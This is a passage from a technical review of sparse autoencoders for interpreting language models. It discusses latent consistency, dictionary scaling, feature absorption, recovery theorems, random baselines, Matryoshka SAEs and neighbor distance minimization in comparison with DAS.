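| SAE | Artificial data: directions | Artificial data: active latents | Pythia: directions | Pythia: active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| iSAE | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the artificial data, the full method is almost perfectly consistent. Plain TopK is at a disadvantage there because the atoms have both positive and negative strengths, so it needs two latents for each one. On Pythia, the simplest change gives the best agreement, and the full method does slightly worse than the baseline despite having the lowest reconstruction error of the four. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck. It is also possible that real activations don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions, in which case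 better training would not be enough.

More consistent latents were no better at matching concepts chosen in advance. On a standard test that uses labels to select a few latents for each concept, all four SAEs scored between 0.906 and 0.909. If instability were a main reason SAEs trail supervised methods, AbsTopK's better agreement should have raised its score, but it scored lowest by a tiny margin.

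Barez and colleagues describe a different remedy that changes the language model instead of the SAE. Researchers can keep an SAE fixed and fine-tune the model around it until the model's activations are sparse sums of weakly overlapping directions. The sparse description is then unique, and the model largely keeps its performance. This makes the fine-tuned model easier to decompose but doesn't reveal how the original model stored its variables.

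### A supervised ceiling on artificial data

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that they found the true variables. Researchers can check this only with data whose true variables they know, as in the artificial test in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. The SAEs in that test approached a supervised ceiling, which came from a network trained on the variables' true values.

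Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, predicts when an SAE should succeed. To recover n variables of which k are active at once, the compressed activations need roughly a constant times k ln(n/k) dimensions. With 1,000 variables and 10 active, that is about 46 times the constant. The supervised network scored close to 1 above this threshold. Below it, both methods got worse because the compressed activations no longer contained enough information.

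The same formula gives about 355 dimensions for 16,384 atoms with 64 active, and GPT-2's activations have 768. So the number of dimensions alone may not prevent recovery, at least if the atoms are as well spread as random directions. Gerasimov and colleagues found crowded subspaces, which suggests that many atoms are closer together than random directions would be.

Apart from the lenient scoring, other conditions favoured the SAE. It had exactly as many latents as there were true variables, it activated the correct number of them, and the variables were uncorrelated. The supervised network also differed from DAS. It learned from the full list of true variables, whereas DAS searches for one target through its effect on a model's output. The test therefore supports the prediction of compressed sensing but provides little evidence about the gap on MIB.

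### Unique dictionaries that miss the target

A dictionary can be unique and still lack the variable an analyst wants. In the version of the coloured-shapes example with only four different activations, every training run might learn the same four composed latents, none of which represents red alone. Barez and colleagues similarly note that a latent can respond to a single concept and help reconstruct the activations without being a meaningful unit in the model's computation.

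Correlations between atoms cause a further problem, because the theorems rely on each atom occurring with varied sets of other atoms. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) derives a co-occurrence threshold for its own SAE training algorithm, which can recover all the features only if they occur together less often than that. Real concepts often exceed any such threshold in one direction. For example, if every text about dogs also activates an atom for animals, then every group that contains "dog" also contains "animal", and the singleton intersection property fails for "dog". A latent that mixes the two can then replace the pure "dog" latent.

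If two atoms always occur together, sparsity can determine at most the plane they span. If the atoms are perpendicular and their strengths are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the activations form the same round cloud in that plane as in the first example, so no unsupervised method can find the two directions. With labels for one atom, a simple regression would still find its direction.

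## Do larger dictionaries close the gap?

SAEs may trail DAS because their dictionaries are too small. Smith and colleagues listed missing atoms among the possible reasons for their probing results, and a larger dictionary might include those atoms.

### Reconstruction improves with size

In 2024, Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 activations and found that the reconstruction error follows a formula with two terms. One term shrinks as a power of the number of latents, and the other stays constant. If always predicting the average activation counts as an error of 1, then with 32 latents active at once, the formula gives an error of 0.42 for 131,072 latents and 0.30 for 16.8 million, and the error never falls below 0.20. Gao and colleagues suggest that the constant term may come from noise or from structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions.

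"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" reports that, in GPT-2 small, the best single latent generally did better on 61 classification tasks when the SAE had more latents. But even a very large SAE loses a lot. When GPT-4's activations were replaced with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million latents, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute.

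Gao and colleagues also warned against treating reconstruction as the goal. An infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each its own latent, yet reveal nothing about how the model works.

Results on practical tasks are less regular. In *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, the effect of going from 16,000 to 65,000 latents depended on the SAE's design and on how many latents were active. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) says that reconstruction in that benchmark generally improves with size, while performance on other tasks often levels off or gets worse.

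### Splitting and absorption

When a dictionary grows, several narrow latents often replace one broad latent, which is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied it in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using the first letters of words, where the right answer is always known. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, they found two latents for words that start with L, one for the lower-case letter and one for the capital. This kind of splitting does little harm, because an analyst can select both latents.

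Splitting also doesn't have to go on forever. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the number of features that SAEs found in a small network levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough, but kept rising if the penalty was weak.

Feature absorption is more damaging. Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S, but it stayed inactive on the word "short", where a second latent that responds to "short" in any capitalisation was active instead. The second latent's direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the first latent's cosine, but it activates about five times as strongly. It therefore adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent normally would. Setting the second latent to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the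 first letter, but this had no significant effect once they had removed the probe's direction from that latent.

The sparsity penalty explains this, just as it favoured a "red square" latent over separate latents for colour and shape. Activating a single latent along the sum of "starts with S" and "short" incurs a smaller penalty than activating two separate latents. Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use this combined latent whenever "short" occurs and switch the general "starts with S" latent off.

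Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four artificial features and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with a second, the first feature's latent absorbed the second's direction, and the other two features were unaffected.

Absorption interferes with interchange interventions. Suppose the base word is "short", the counterfactual is "table", and the target variable is whether the word starts with S. The general starts-with-S latent is inactive on both words, so swapping it changes nothing. Swapping the latent for "short" removes the S, but also the rest of the word's meaning. DAS avoids this problem because it doesn't use the dictionary.

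Among public SAEs for Gemma-2 2B, absorption was more common with 65,000 latents than with 16,000, and more common when fewer latents were active. Presumably a larger dictionary has more latents for specific words, and each of them can absorb a general feature. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and none of the Gemma SAEs matched a linear probe at detecting first letters. They concluded that changing the size or sparsity was unlikely to be enough to fix absorption.

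### A theory in which size helps

The theory of atoms and molecules by Peng and colleagues (October 2026) implies the opposite. It starts from one postulate, a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis. A model has M atoms, and every activation is a sum of at most K of them with non-negative strengths. The atoms must also satisfy half of the restricted isometry property:

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

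Here A is the matrix of atoms, γ is a fixed positive number, and v is any list with at most 2K non-zero entries.

The first theorem is that the atoms are the only efficient dictionary, assuming that every group of K atoms occurs, with enough variety in their strengths. Any dictionary that meets the same condition and rebuilds every activation exactly needs at least K active latents. If it has fewer than M latents in total, it must sometimes use at least 2K at once. If it has exactly M latents and uses at most K at once, it consists of the atoms themselves. The theorem doesn't rule out a different dictionary with more than M latents.

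Real SAEs probably have far fewer latents than the model has atoms, and they never rebuild activations exactly. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem, the recovery principle. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active. For a dictionary with m latents, add up the shares of all the atoms beyond the m most common:

T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + …

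The dictionary is guaranteed to contain atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. "Contain" means both that some latent points in nearly the same direction as the atom and that it is active on nearly the same inputs.

The theorem assumes that every input has exactly K active atoms and that, for any two atoms, each is sometimes active without the other. It also requires the dictionary to use at most K latents per input and to have a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the lowest possible for its size. The proof shows that, for every common group of atoms, such a dictionary has a group of latents that spans almost the same subspace. It then isolates single atoms by intersecting these subspaces, much as Hillar and Sommer's argument does.

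### How many atoms does the theorem guarantee?

Suppose the prevalence of atoms follows a power law with exponent 1.5, so that pᵢ is proportional to i^(−1.5), and that M is much larger than m. The sum T(m) is then roughly proportional to 2m^(−0.5), and the condition becomes

i^(−1.5) ≥ 2C · m^(−0.5)

Solving for i gives

i ≤ (2C)^(−2/3) · m^(1/3)

The guaranteed number of atoms therefore grows as the cube root of the dictionary's size. Going from 4,096 to 131,072 latents makes the dictionary 32 times larger but guarantees only about 3.2 times as many atoms. Even if C were as low as 1, the guarantee would be 10 atoms for the smaller dictionary and 32 for the larger one. With an exponent of 2, the guaranteed number would grow as the square root of the dictionary's size.

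Peng and colleagues think the true share of atoms recovered is much higher than their theorem guarantees, because their proof covers any dictionary with a low enough error and doesn't use the specific structure of the best one. They trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with 512 dimensions, up to 4,096 atoms and eight atoms active at once, and these recovered a much larger share than the guarantee.

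If all atoms are equally common, T(m) stays large until the dictionary is nearly as large as the set of atoms, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing for smaller dictionaries. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports a similar pattern for artificial features that were each active on 20% of inputs. SAEs generally began to resolve pairs of features reliably only when they had about as many latents as there were features.

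### Why a lost feature might return

Absorption seems to contradict the recovery principle. The second theorem doesn't cover absorption, because an atom such as "short" never occurs without "starts with S". Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for such hierarchies, in which a parent atom is active whenever one of its children is.

One explanation of feature splitting uses an example with three atoms, one each for pets, cats and dogs. If the dictionary has only one latent for the three, the best choice is a mixture that is active for every pet. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no single latent is active for all pets. With three, there is room for a general pet latent and one for each animal. A parent feature can thus disappear as a dictionary grows and return when it grows further.

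The theorem for hierarchies guarantees that latents are active on the right inputs, but not that they have the right directions. For example, the cat latent could point along "cat minus half of pet" if the pet latent became stronger on cats to compensate. Both latents would still be active on the right inputs, but an interchange intervention that swapped only the cat latent would also change how strongly the activation represents "pet". A dictionary can therefore pass a detection test and still fail on IIA.

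### Tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two large embedding models, from Google and Nvidia. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, and increased the number of active latents from 32 in the smaller SAEs to 128 in the two largest.

If larger SAEs keep the atoms that smaller ones found and add new ones, the latents of a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 73% of directions in one model and 69% in the other had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 at all five larger sizes. In the SAEs with 32,768 latents, the shares were 48% and 39%, even though these latents had to reappear at just two larger sizes. The theory can explain the drop, since the additional latents should represent rarer atoms, which are harder to recover. More common latents were indeed more likely to reappear and to be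 shared by SAEs trained on different text.

Peng and colleagues used three hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. They used labels to pick the best latent for each category, then tested it on new examples. At every level of all three hierarchies, average scores were highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents.

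The clearest example of a feature that returned is "starts with a". The table shows how often the best latent for this feature was active on words with each of four different beginnings.

| Latents in the SAE | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" had absorbed part of the "a" direction. At 131,072, the general latent covered all four groups again. But the largest SAE also had 128 active latents per input, four times as many as the smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs the same number, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. This fits Chanin and colleagues' finding that absorption was worse in sparser SAEs, so adding latents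 without relaxing the limit may not help.

These results are encouraging for larger dictionaries, but they measure how well SAEs agree with one another and how well they detect known categories. Peng and colleagues did not run interchange interventions or compare SAEs with DAS. They also used embeddings of whole texts, whereas MIB uses the residual stream of a model generating an answer. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next test.

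In the city test, the SAEs could detect a city's continent only when the text asked which continent the city is in. Without that question, no size of SAE detected it reliably.

### Common atoms come first

An SAE's loss rewards a latent for how much it improves reconstruction over all the training text. The loss doesn't measure how much an atom affects the model's answers. In Peng and colleagues' theory, dictionaries therefore recover atoms in order of prevalence as they grow, so they recover a rare variable late even if it determines the answer whenever it occurs.

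The position of the correct option may be such a variable, because multiple-choice questions are a small part of ordinary text. Suppose, again with an exponent of 1.5, that its atoms are a million times rarer than the most common atom. They would then rank around 10,000th, so a dictionary that recovered atoms strictly in order would need about 10,000 latents to reach them. Even with C = 1, the theorem guarantees their recovery only for a dictionary with about four trillion latents. The real requirement is presumably somewhere in between, but nobody knows where. DAS doesn't have this problem because all its training pairs contain the target variable.

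Larger dictionaries may also use their extra latents on features they already represent. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) studies features that form a curve or surface, such as the circle of weekdays. An SAE can cover a circle with a few latents, each active on one arc, and then keep lowering its loss by using more latents for shorter arcs. If the loss on a common circle falls slowly enough as latents are added, adding more of them reduces the total loss more than adding a latent for a rare new feature. In one simulation with a single feature of this kind, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

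Michaud and colleagues don't know whether this happens in real models. When they trained SAEs on artificial circles and spheres whose points also varied in their distance from the centre, the benefit of extra latents levelled off early. If real features vary in the same way, they may cause little trouble. Peng and colleagues suggest that such curves may consist of ordinary atoms that tend to occur together.

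### SAEs that recover few atoms

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) gave SAEs as many latents as there were atoms, so dictionary size could not be the problem. Their artificial activations had 100 dimensions, and each was a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 random atoms. They trained TopK, BatchTopK (which limits the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs), JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs, all set to the correct average number of active latents.

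When all atoms were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. With BatchTopK, for example, only 3 of the 3,200 atoms had a matching latent (cosine similarity above 0.8). Those three designs still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations.

In the more realistic version, some atoms were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the atoms and the other three only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the atoms they found were among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the true atoms.

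### How well do random dictionaries score?

Nobody knows the true atoms of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three versions that kept part of the SAE random:

- the frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value;
- the soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only within a cosine of 0.8 of its starting value;
- the frozen encoder keeps the weights that determine which inputs activate a latent at their random starting values, and learns only the thresholds and the decoder.

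The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma-2 2B. The probe uses labels to pick the single best latent for a concept. Causal editing uses RAVEL and a trained mask, much like the SAE method in MIB.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
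| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The latents of the soft-frozen SAE were also almost as easy to describe in words as those of the trained one, scoring 0.88 on an automatic test compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, and that the usual tests can't show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

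Saying that the baselines match trained SAEs slightly overstates the result. The frozen decoder is the best baseline for probing, but the soft-frozen decoder is the best for editing. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, though often by small margins. In two of the three layers, the editing scores of trained and random SAEs were almost all between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5, so the results for those layers mostly show that neither kind of SAE could edit the model.

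The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given atom, but a latent that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that atom. Results under stricter limits are more informative. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of only about 0.3 with the atom, but the editing score was still 0.68.

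A larger SAE could score higher because its latents are better, or only because the analyst has more of them to choose from and some will correlate with the target by chance. Comparing it with a frozen dictionary of the same size would help separate these explanations.

### Do the two papers conflict?

Peng and colleagues expect larger SAEs to find more atoms, while Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs of the right size missed most of them. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the papers used different SAEs, data and measures.

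Peng and colleagues used only TopK SAEs, which limit the number of active latents on every input, as their theorem requires. TopK was also by far the most successful design on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. It kept its advantage on *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data with more realistic correlations. There, Korznikov and colleagues measured the average cosine between each true feature and its closest latent. TopK scored 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100, compared with 0.32 and 0.49 for BatchTopK, so the number of active latents again made a large difference. But on real activations, random versions of TopK came about as close to the trained SAE as random versions of the other designs did.

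The artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues were also much harder. By the formula from compressed sensing, recovering 3,200 atoms with 20 active at once requires about 101 dimensions times a constant, and the data had 100. For Peng and colleagues' simulations, the formula gives about 50 dimensions times the same constant, and the data had 512. TopK recovered the atoms almost perfectly when they were equally common, so recovery was possible in 100 dimensions, but there was little room for error.

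The recovery principle also applies only to SAEs that come close to the lowest possible error. In Korznikov and colleagues' data, the true atoms could rebuild every activation exactly, but the trained SAEs left 29% of the variance unexplained. Either training got stuck or the simple encoder couldn't identify the active atoms. Their failure doesn't refute the theorem, which doesn't cover such SAEs, but it does show that an analyst can't assume training will satisfy the theorem's conditions.

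Low reconstruction error isn't sufficient for recovering the dictionary either. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on artificial data in which some features occur only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but none recovered the full dictionary. The latent closest to a true feature typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with it. The SAEs had about ten times as many active latents as there were active features, so they didn't meet the theorem's sparsity condition.

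Random directions can't explain Peng and colleagues' first main result, that latents reappear in larger SAEs. In 3,072 dimensions, even the closest of 131,072 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with a given latent, far below the 0.7 needed for a match. When Peng and colleagues retrained an SAE with 4,096 latents from a different random start, 87% of its directions reappeared. The random baselines are a bigger concern for the other main result, from tests on letters, cities and species, because those tests use labels to pick the best latent from a growing pool and did not include frozen dictionaries.

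According to both papers, SAEs learn common atoms first, but the papers differ on how many of the rarer atoms SAEs go on to learn. Neither measures whether the variables in MIB are among the atoms learned. To test this, researchers could train TopK SAEs of increasing size on the residual stream, raise the number of active latents along with the size, and compare their IIA with that of DAS and of frozen dictionaries.

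## Can a better unsupervised objective supply what sparsity lacks?

A larger dictionary trained on the same loss is still rewarded only for accurate reconstruction and sparsity. A new objective can start from a better assumption about how models store variables, or use more information about the model. Without any labels, it can use the model's weights, outputs and gradients (which measure how sensitive the outputs are to each direction) as well as its activations.

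| Objective | What the loss depends on | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | Activations | Few latents are active at once |
| Matryoshka SAE | Activations | Broad features should work without the narrow ones |
| Neighbor distance minimization | Activations | Variables occupy separate, nearly independent subspaces |
| End-to-end SAE | Activations and outputs | Few latents are enough to preserve the output |
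| Parameter decomposition | Weights, activations and outputs | Few pieces of the weights matter on each input |

The modified SAE of Nelson and colleagues, which penalizes overlap between latents, also uses activations alone.

None of these losses depends on the target variable. An objective stops being unsupervised when its loss does depend on the target, as it would if researchers trained on prompt pairs chosen to differ in the target or added an interchange intervention loss. Information about the target can also enter outside the loss, for example when researchers choose a method's settings by its score on the target.

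### What the optimum of a sparse objective looks like

Some faults of SAEs may come from poor training and others from the loss itself. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that every optimum of the standard loss must meet, whether or not the data consist of sparse atoms. The analysis leaves out the encoder and gives each input whatever non-negative atom strengths minimise the loss.

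One condition concerns pairs of latents. Take the inputs on which the first latent is inactive, and let a and b be the second latent's lowest and highest strengths on them. If μ is the second latent's average strength over all inputs, and it is sometimes inactive, the cosine between the two directions must satisfy

1 − b/μ ≤ cosine ≤ 1 − a/μ

For two independent sparse features, a is zero and b is usually more than twice μ, so the condition allows any angle. If the first latent instead stands for "dog" and the second for "labrador", the second is never active without the first, because every labrador is a dog. Both a and b are then zero, and the cosine has to be 1. A dictionary with separate directions for "dog" and "labrador", each active whenever its concept is present, is therefore not even a local optimum. Splitting and absorption both avoid this problem by making the latents mutually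 exclusive.

Better optimisation can't fix this, because the loss rules out the dictionary an analyst would want. Peng and colleagues saw general latents return in large SAEs, but they used TopK SAEs, which have no penalty on strengths, so Dorrell's condition doesn't apply to them directly.

Dorrell shows that if the dictionary leaves out "labrador", the optimal "dog" direction must still tilt towards the missing "labrador" direction, even if the model stores the two at right angles. An interchange intervention on "dog" would therefore also carry over a little of "labrador".

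With an unlimited number of latents, the optimum is even less useful. If an input activates two latents that point in different directions, a single latent pointing straight at that input can reconstruct it equally well with a smaller total strength. The best dictionary therefore has one latent for every ray from the decoder's offset c that contains data. If every prompt produced an activation on its own ray, each prompt would get its own latent, and no latent would represent the position of the correct answer.

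Dorrell also solves the case in which the data vary along a single line. The optimum then needs at most two latents, which point in opposite directions, and it needs the second only if the variable is above its minimum on more than half of the inputs. Sparsity therefore doesn't always rule out such opposite pairs, which would let a dictionary copy a DAS subspace, but the result is weak evidence about data with thousands of other dimensions.

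Dorrell checked about 3,700 latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small to see whether real SAEs behave this way. On text like the SAE's training data, none of the 14 million pairs of latents violated the condition. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on code. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so passing doesn't prove that an SAE is optimal. But the result fits the view that the loss rewards many of the odd latents, in which case the loss has to change.

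### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss to prevent absorption. They put the latents in a fixed order and require the first few thousand to rebuild the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. If x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

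loss = sum over the chosen sizes m of ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

A simple case shows why this helps. Suppose the activation for the word "short" is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". Suppose also that the smallest group contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent. The group's squared error is 1 if the "starts with S" latent is active on this word, but 2 if the "short" latent has absorbed it and left it inactive. The full dictionary reconstructs the activation perfectly either way, so an ordinary reconstruction loss is the same in both cases.

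Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2 2B with 65,536 latents and five nested sizes, the smallest with 2,048 latents. With 40 latents active on average, the absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE usually needed only one latent to represent each first letter, while the ordinary SAE split the information across three. The drawbacks were modest, with the share of variance explained falling from 72% to 70% and training taking about 50% longer. The Matryoshka SAEs also did better on tests that remove one concept and check that others remain, and most of their scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew.

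Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the problems of large SAEs come from short-sighted training objectives and are not fundamental. Their results support this well for absorption, but the protection against it is weakest for rare features. The last 34,816 latents appear only in the full reconstruction, so if a general feature and its special cases all fall in that group, the incentive to absorb is the same as in an ordinary SAE. A variable such as the answer position is likely to get a late place, because early places go to latents that reduce the error over all training text.

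Matryoshka SAEs are still among the strongest designs on SAEBench, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, but the nested loss doesn't guarantee that separate training runs, or runs at different sparsity levels, find the same features. Matryoshka SAEs also recovered few atoms in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Bussmann and colleagues didn't compare them with DAS.

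### Neighbor distance minimization

SAEs learn single directions, whereas DAS learns a rotation and takes a block of the rotated coordinates. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduces neighbor distance minimization (NDM), the closest unsupervised counterpart to DAS. NDM also learns a rotation, but it uses no causal model or counterfactual pairs, and it divides the whole activation space into perpendicular subspaces at once.

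The method is based on the idea that two features that never occur together can be in superposition, sharing dimensions, with little interference. The previous word in a text, for example, can't be both "Alice" and "Bob". Features that exclude one another form a group, which acts like a variable whose values are the features. Features from different groups do occur together, so a model can reduce interference by keeping the groups perpendicular.

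Huang and Hahn tested this with a small network that compresses 40 features into 12 dimensions and then rebuilds them. The features formed two groups of 20. For each group, 75% of inputs activated one randomly chosen feature, and the rest activated none. After training, features from different groups were perpendicular, while those in the same group overlapped. Each group took up five dimensions.

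*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) makes a related theoretical prediction that language models will represent each conditionally independent factor behind the data in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others.

NDM tries to find such subspaces from the activations alone:

1. Start with an orthogonal matrix R and divide the rotated coordinates into small blocks of equal size.
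2. For each activation, look at one block at a time and find the other activation that is closest within that block.
3. Adjust R to shorten these distances.
4. At regular intervals, estimate how much the contents of each block reveal about those of every other block, and merge pairs that reveal too much.
5. Stop when no pair is above the threshold.

Written out, the quantity that training minimises is

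loss = average over n of Σₛ ‖(Rxₙ)ₛ − (Rxₙ₍ₛ₎)ₛ‖

where xₙ is an activation, the subscript s picks out one block, and xₙ₍ₛ₎ is the nearest neighbour of xₙ within that block.

Short nearest-neighbour distances indicate a good division because a block that holds a single group contains only one active feature at a time, so its points lie along a few lines. A block that mixes parts of two groups contains their combinations, which spread out over a plane. With 10,000 random points on a line of length one, the nearest neighbour is about 0.00005 away on average. In a unit square, it is about 0.005 away, or 100 times as far.

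A second justification comes from information theory. Total correlation measures how strongly several blocks depend on one another:

C = H(block 1) + … + H(block S) − H(all blocks together)

H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the values are. Rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole activation, so any rotation that lowers the sum of the separate entropies also lowers C. Nearest-neighbour distances are a standard way to estimate entropy, since tightly packed points have close neighbours. Huang and Hahn call the link to their loss heuristic, because the entropy estimate uses the logarithm of the distance and their loss uses the distance itself.

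The merging step applies the same idea to pairs of blocks. Huang and Hahn take the mutual information between two blocks, which is how much one reveals about the other, divide it by the blocks' combined number of dimensions, and compare the result with the threshold. NDM therefore sets the sizes of its subspaces automatically, whereas the analyst had to choose them in the original DAS.

In the toy network, NDM started with blocks of two dimensions and ended with two blocks of six. Each final block depended almost entirely on one of the two feature groups, although the method never had access to the 40 features. With 400 features in four groups, the result was close but imperfect because the rotation got stuck in a local optimum.

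Independence alone wouldn't be enough for NDM to find the right subspaces. If the sources were normally distributed and the activations formed a round cloud, total correlation would be zero at every angle, so NDM couldn't tell which angle was right. It succeeds in the toy network because exclusive features produce a pattern of lines in the activations.

### NDM on known circuits

There is no list of GPT-2 small's true features, so Huang and Hahn used circuits that earlier researchers had worked out. One circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". To do this, GPT-2 tracks which name appears twice and whether that name came first or second. Another circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

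For each of five pieces of information in these circuits, Huang and Hahn swapped the contents of one subspace at a time between two prompts and measured the change in the output. If a single subspace holds the information, nearly all of the effect should come from that subspace. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for all of it. They regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory.

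A large subspace could score well just because it contains a little information about everything. Huang and Hahn therefore also divided each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions and, separately, by its variance. The table compares NDM with the best baseline, which groups SAE latents that point in similar directions and turns each group into a subspace.

| Information | NDM: effect | SAE groups: effect | NDM: per dimension | SAE groups: per dimension | NDM: per variance | SAE groups: per variance |
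|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Order of names, at the repeated name | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Order of names, at the last token | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Repeated name, at the last token | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Starting year | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.61 |

NDM averages 0.71, the SAE groups 0.56 and a random rotation 0.21. NDM does worse than the SAE groups on three of the 15 measures, all at the last token of the sentences about Mary and John. For the starting year, swapping one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points, while the next most effective of the 13 subspaces lowered it by 5.

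Huang and Hahn got these scores by trying 24 combinations of settings and choosing the one that scored best on the same five tests, so the choice used some information about the targets. That probably doesn't explain the advantage, because they tuned the SAE groups the same way, and 22 of the 24 combinations beat the best result for those groups. The training text made a larger difference. The best average fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when they used OpenWebText instead of the more varied MiniPile.

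NDM also found selective subspaces in larger models. Huang and Hahn gave Qwen2.5-1.5B prompts that falsely state that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and then ask for his field. The model repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. When they replaced the contents of one subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person, it repeated the false answer every time. That subspace seems to carry the model's stored facts about the person. A different subspace mattered mainly for copying the false statement from the prompt.

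### How close is NDM to DAS?

Huang and Hahn did not compare NDM with DAS, and there seems to be no published comparison elsewhere. Their Gini coefficient can't replace one, because it measures whether the effect of a swap is concentrated in one subspace, while IIA measures whether the swap produces the right answer. A subspace could hold nearly all the information about a target and still fail on IIA because it also holds something else.

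The sizes of the subspaces make this likely. NDM started from blocks of 32 dimensions in GPT-2 and 72 in Gemma-2 2B, and merging can only make them larger. DAS used 16 dimensions for the answer position in MIB. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that variables with few possible values probably occupy much smaller subspaces than NDM can currently isolate.

Correlated variables are a deeper problem. DAS can separate two variables that usually occur together if the counterfactual pairs vary them independently, whereas NDM is designed to merge them. Huang and Hahn therefore decided against using the RAVEL attributes as separate targets, since a city's country largely determines its continent. They doubt that a model stores such attributes in separate subspaces, but the DAS results on MIB suggest that the continent, at least, is partly separable. The position and letter of an answer may cause a similar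 problem, because the first option in ordinary text is usually labeled A.

Huang and Hahn also note that the method assumes meaningful subspaces are perpendicular, which may be too strict. They found no clear interpretation for 2 of the 11 subspaces in one GPT-2 layer and 4 of the 13 in another.

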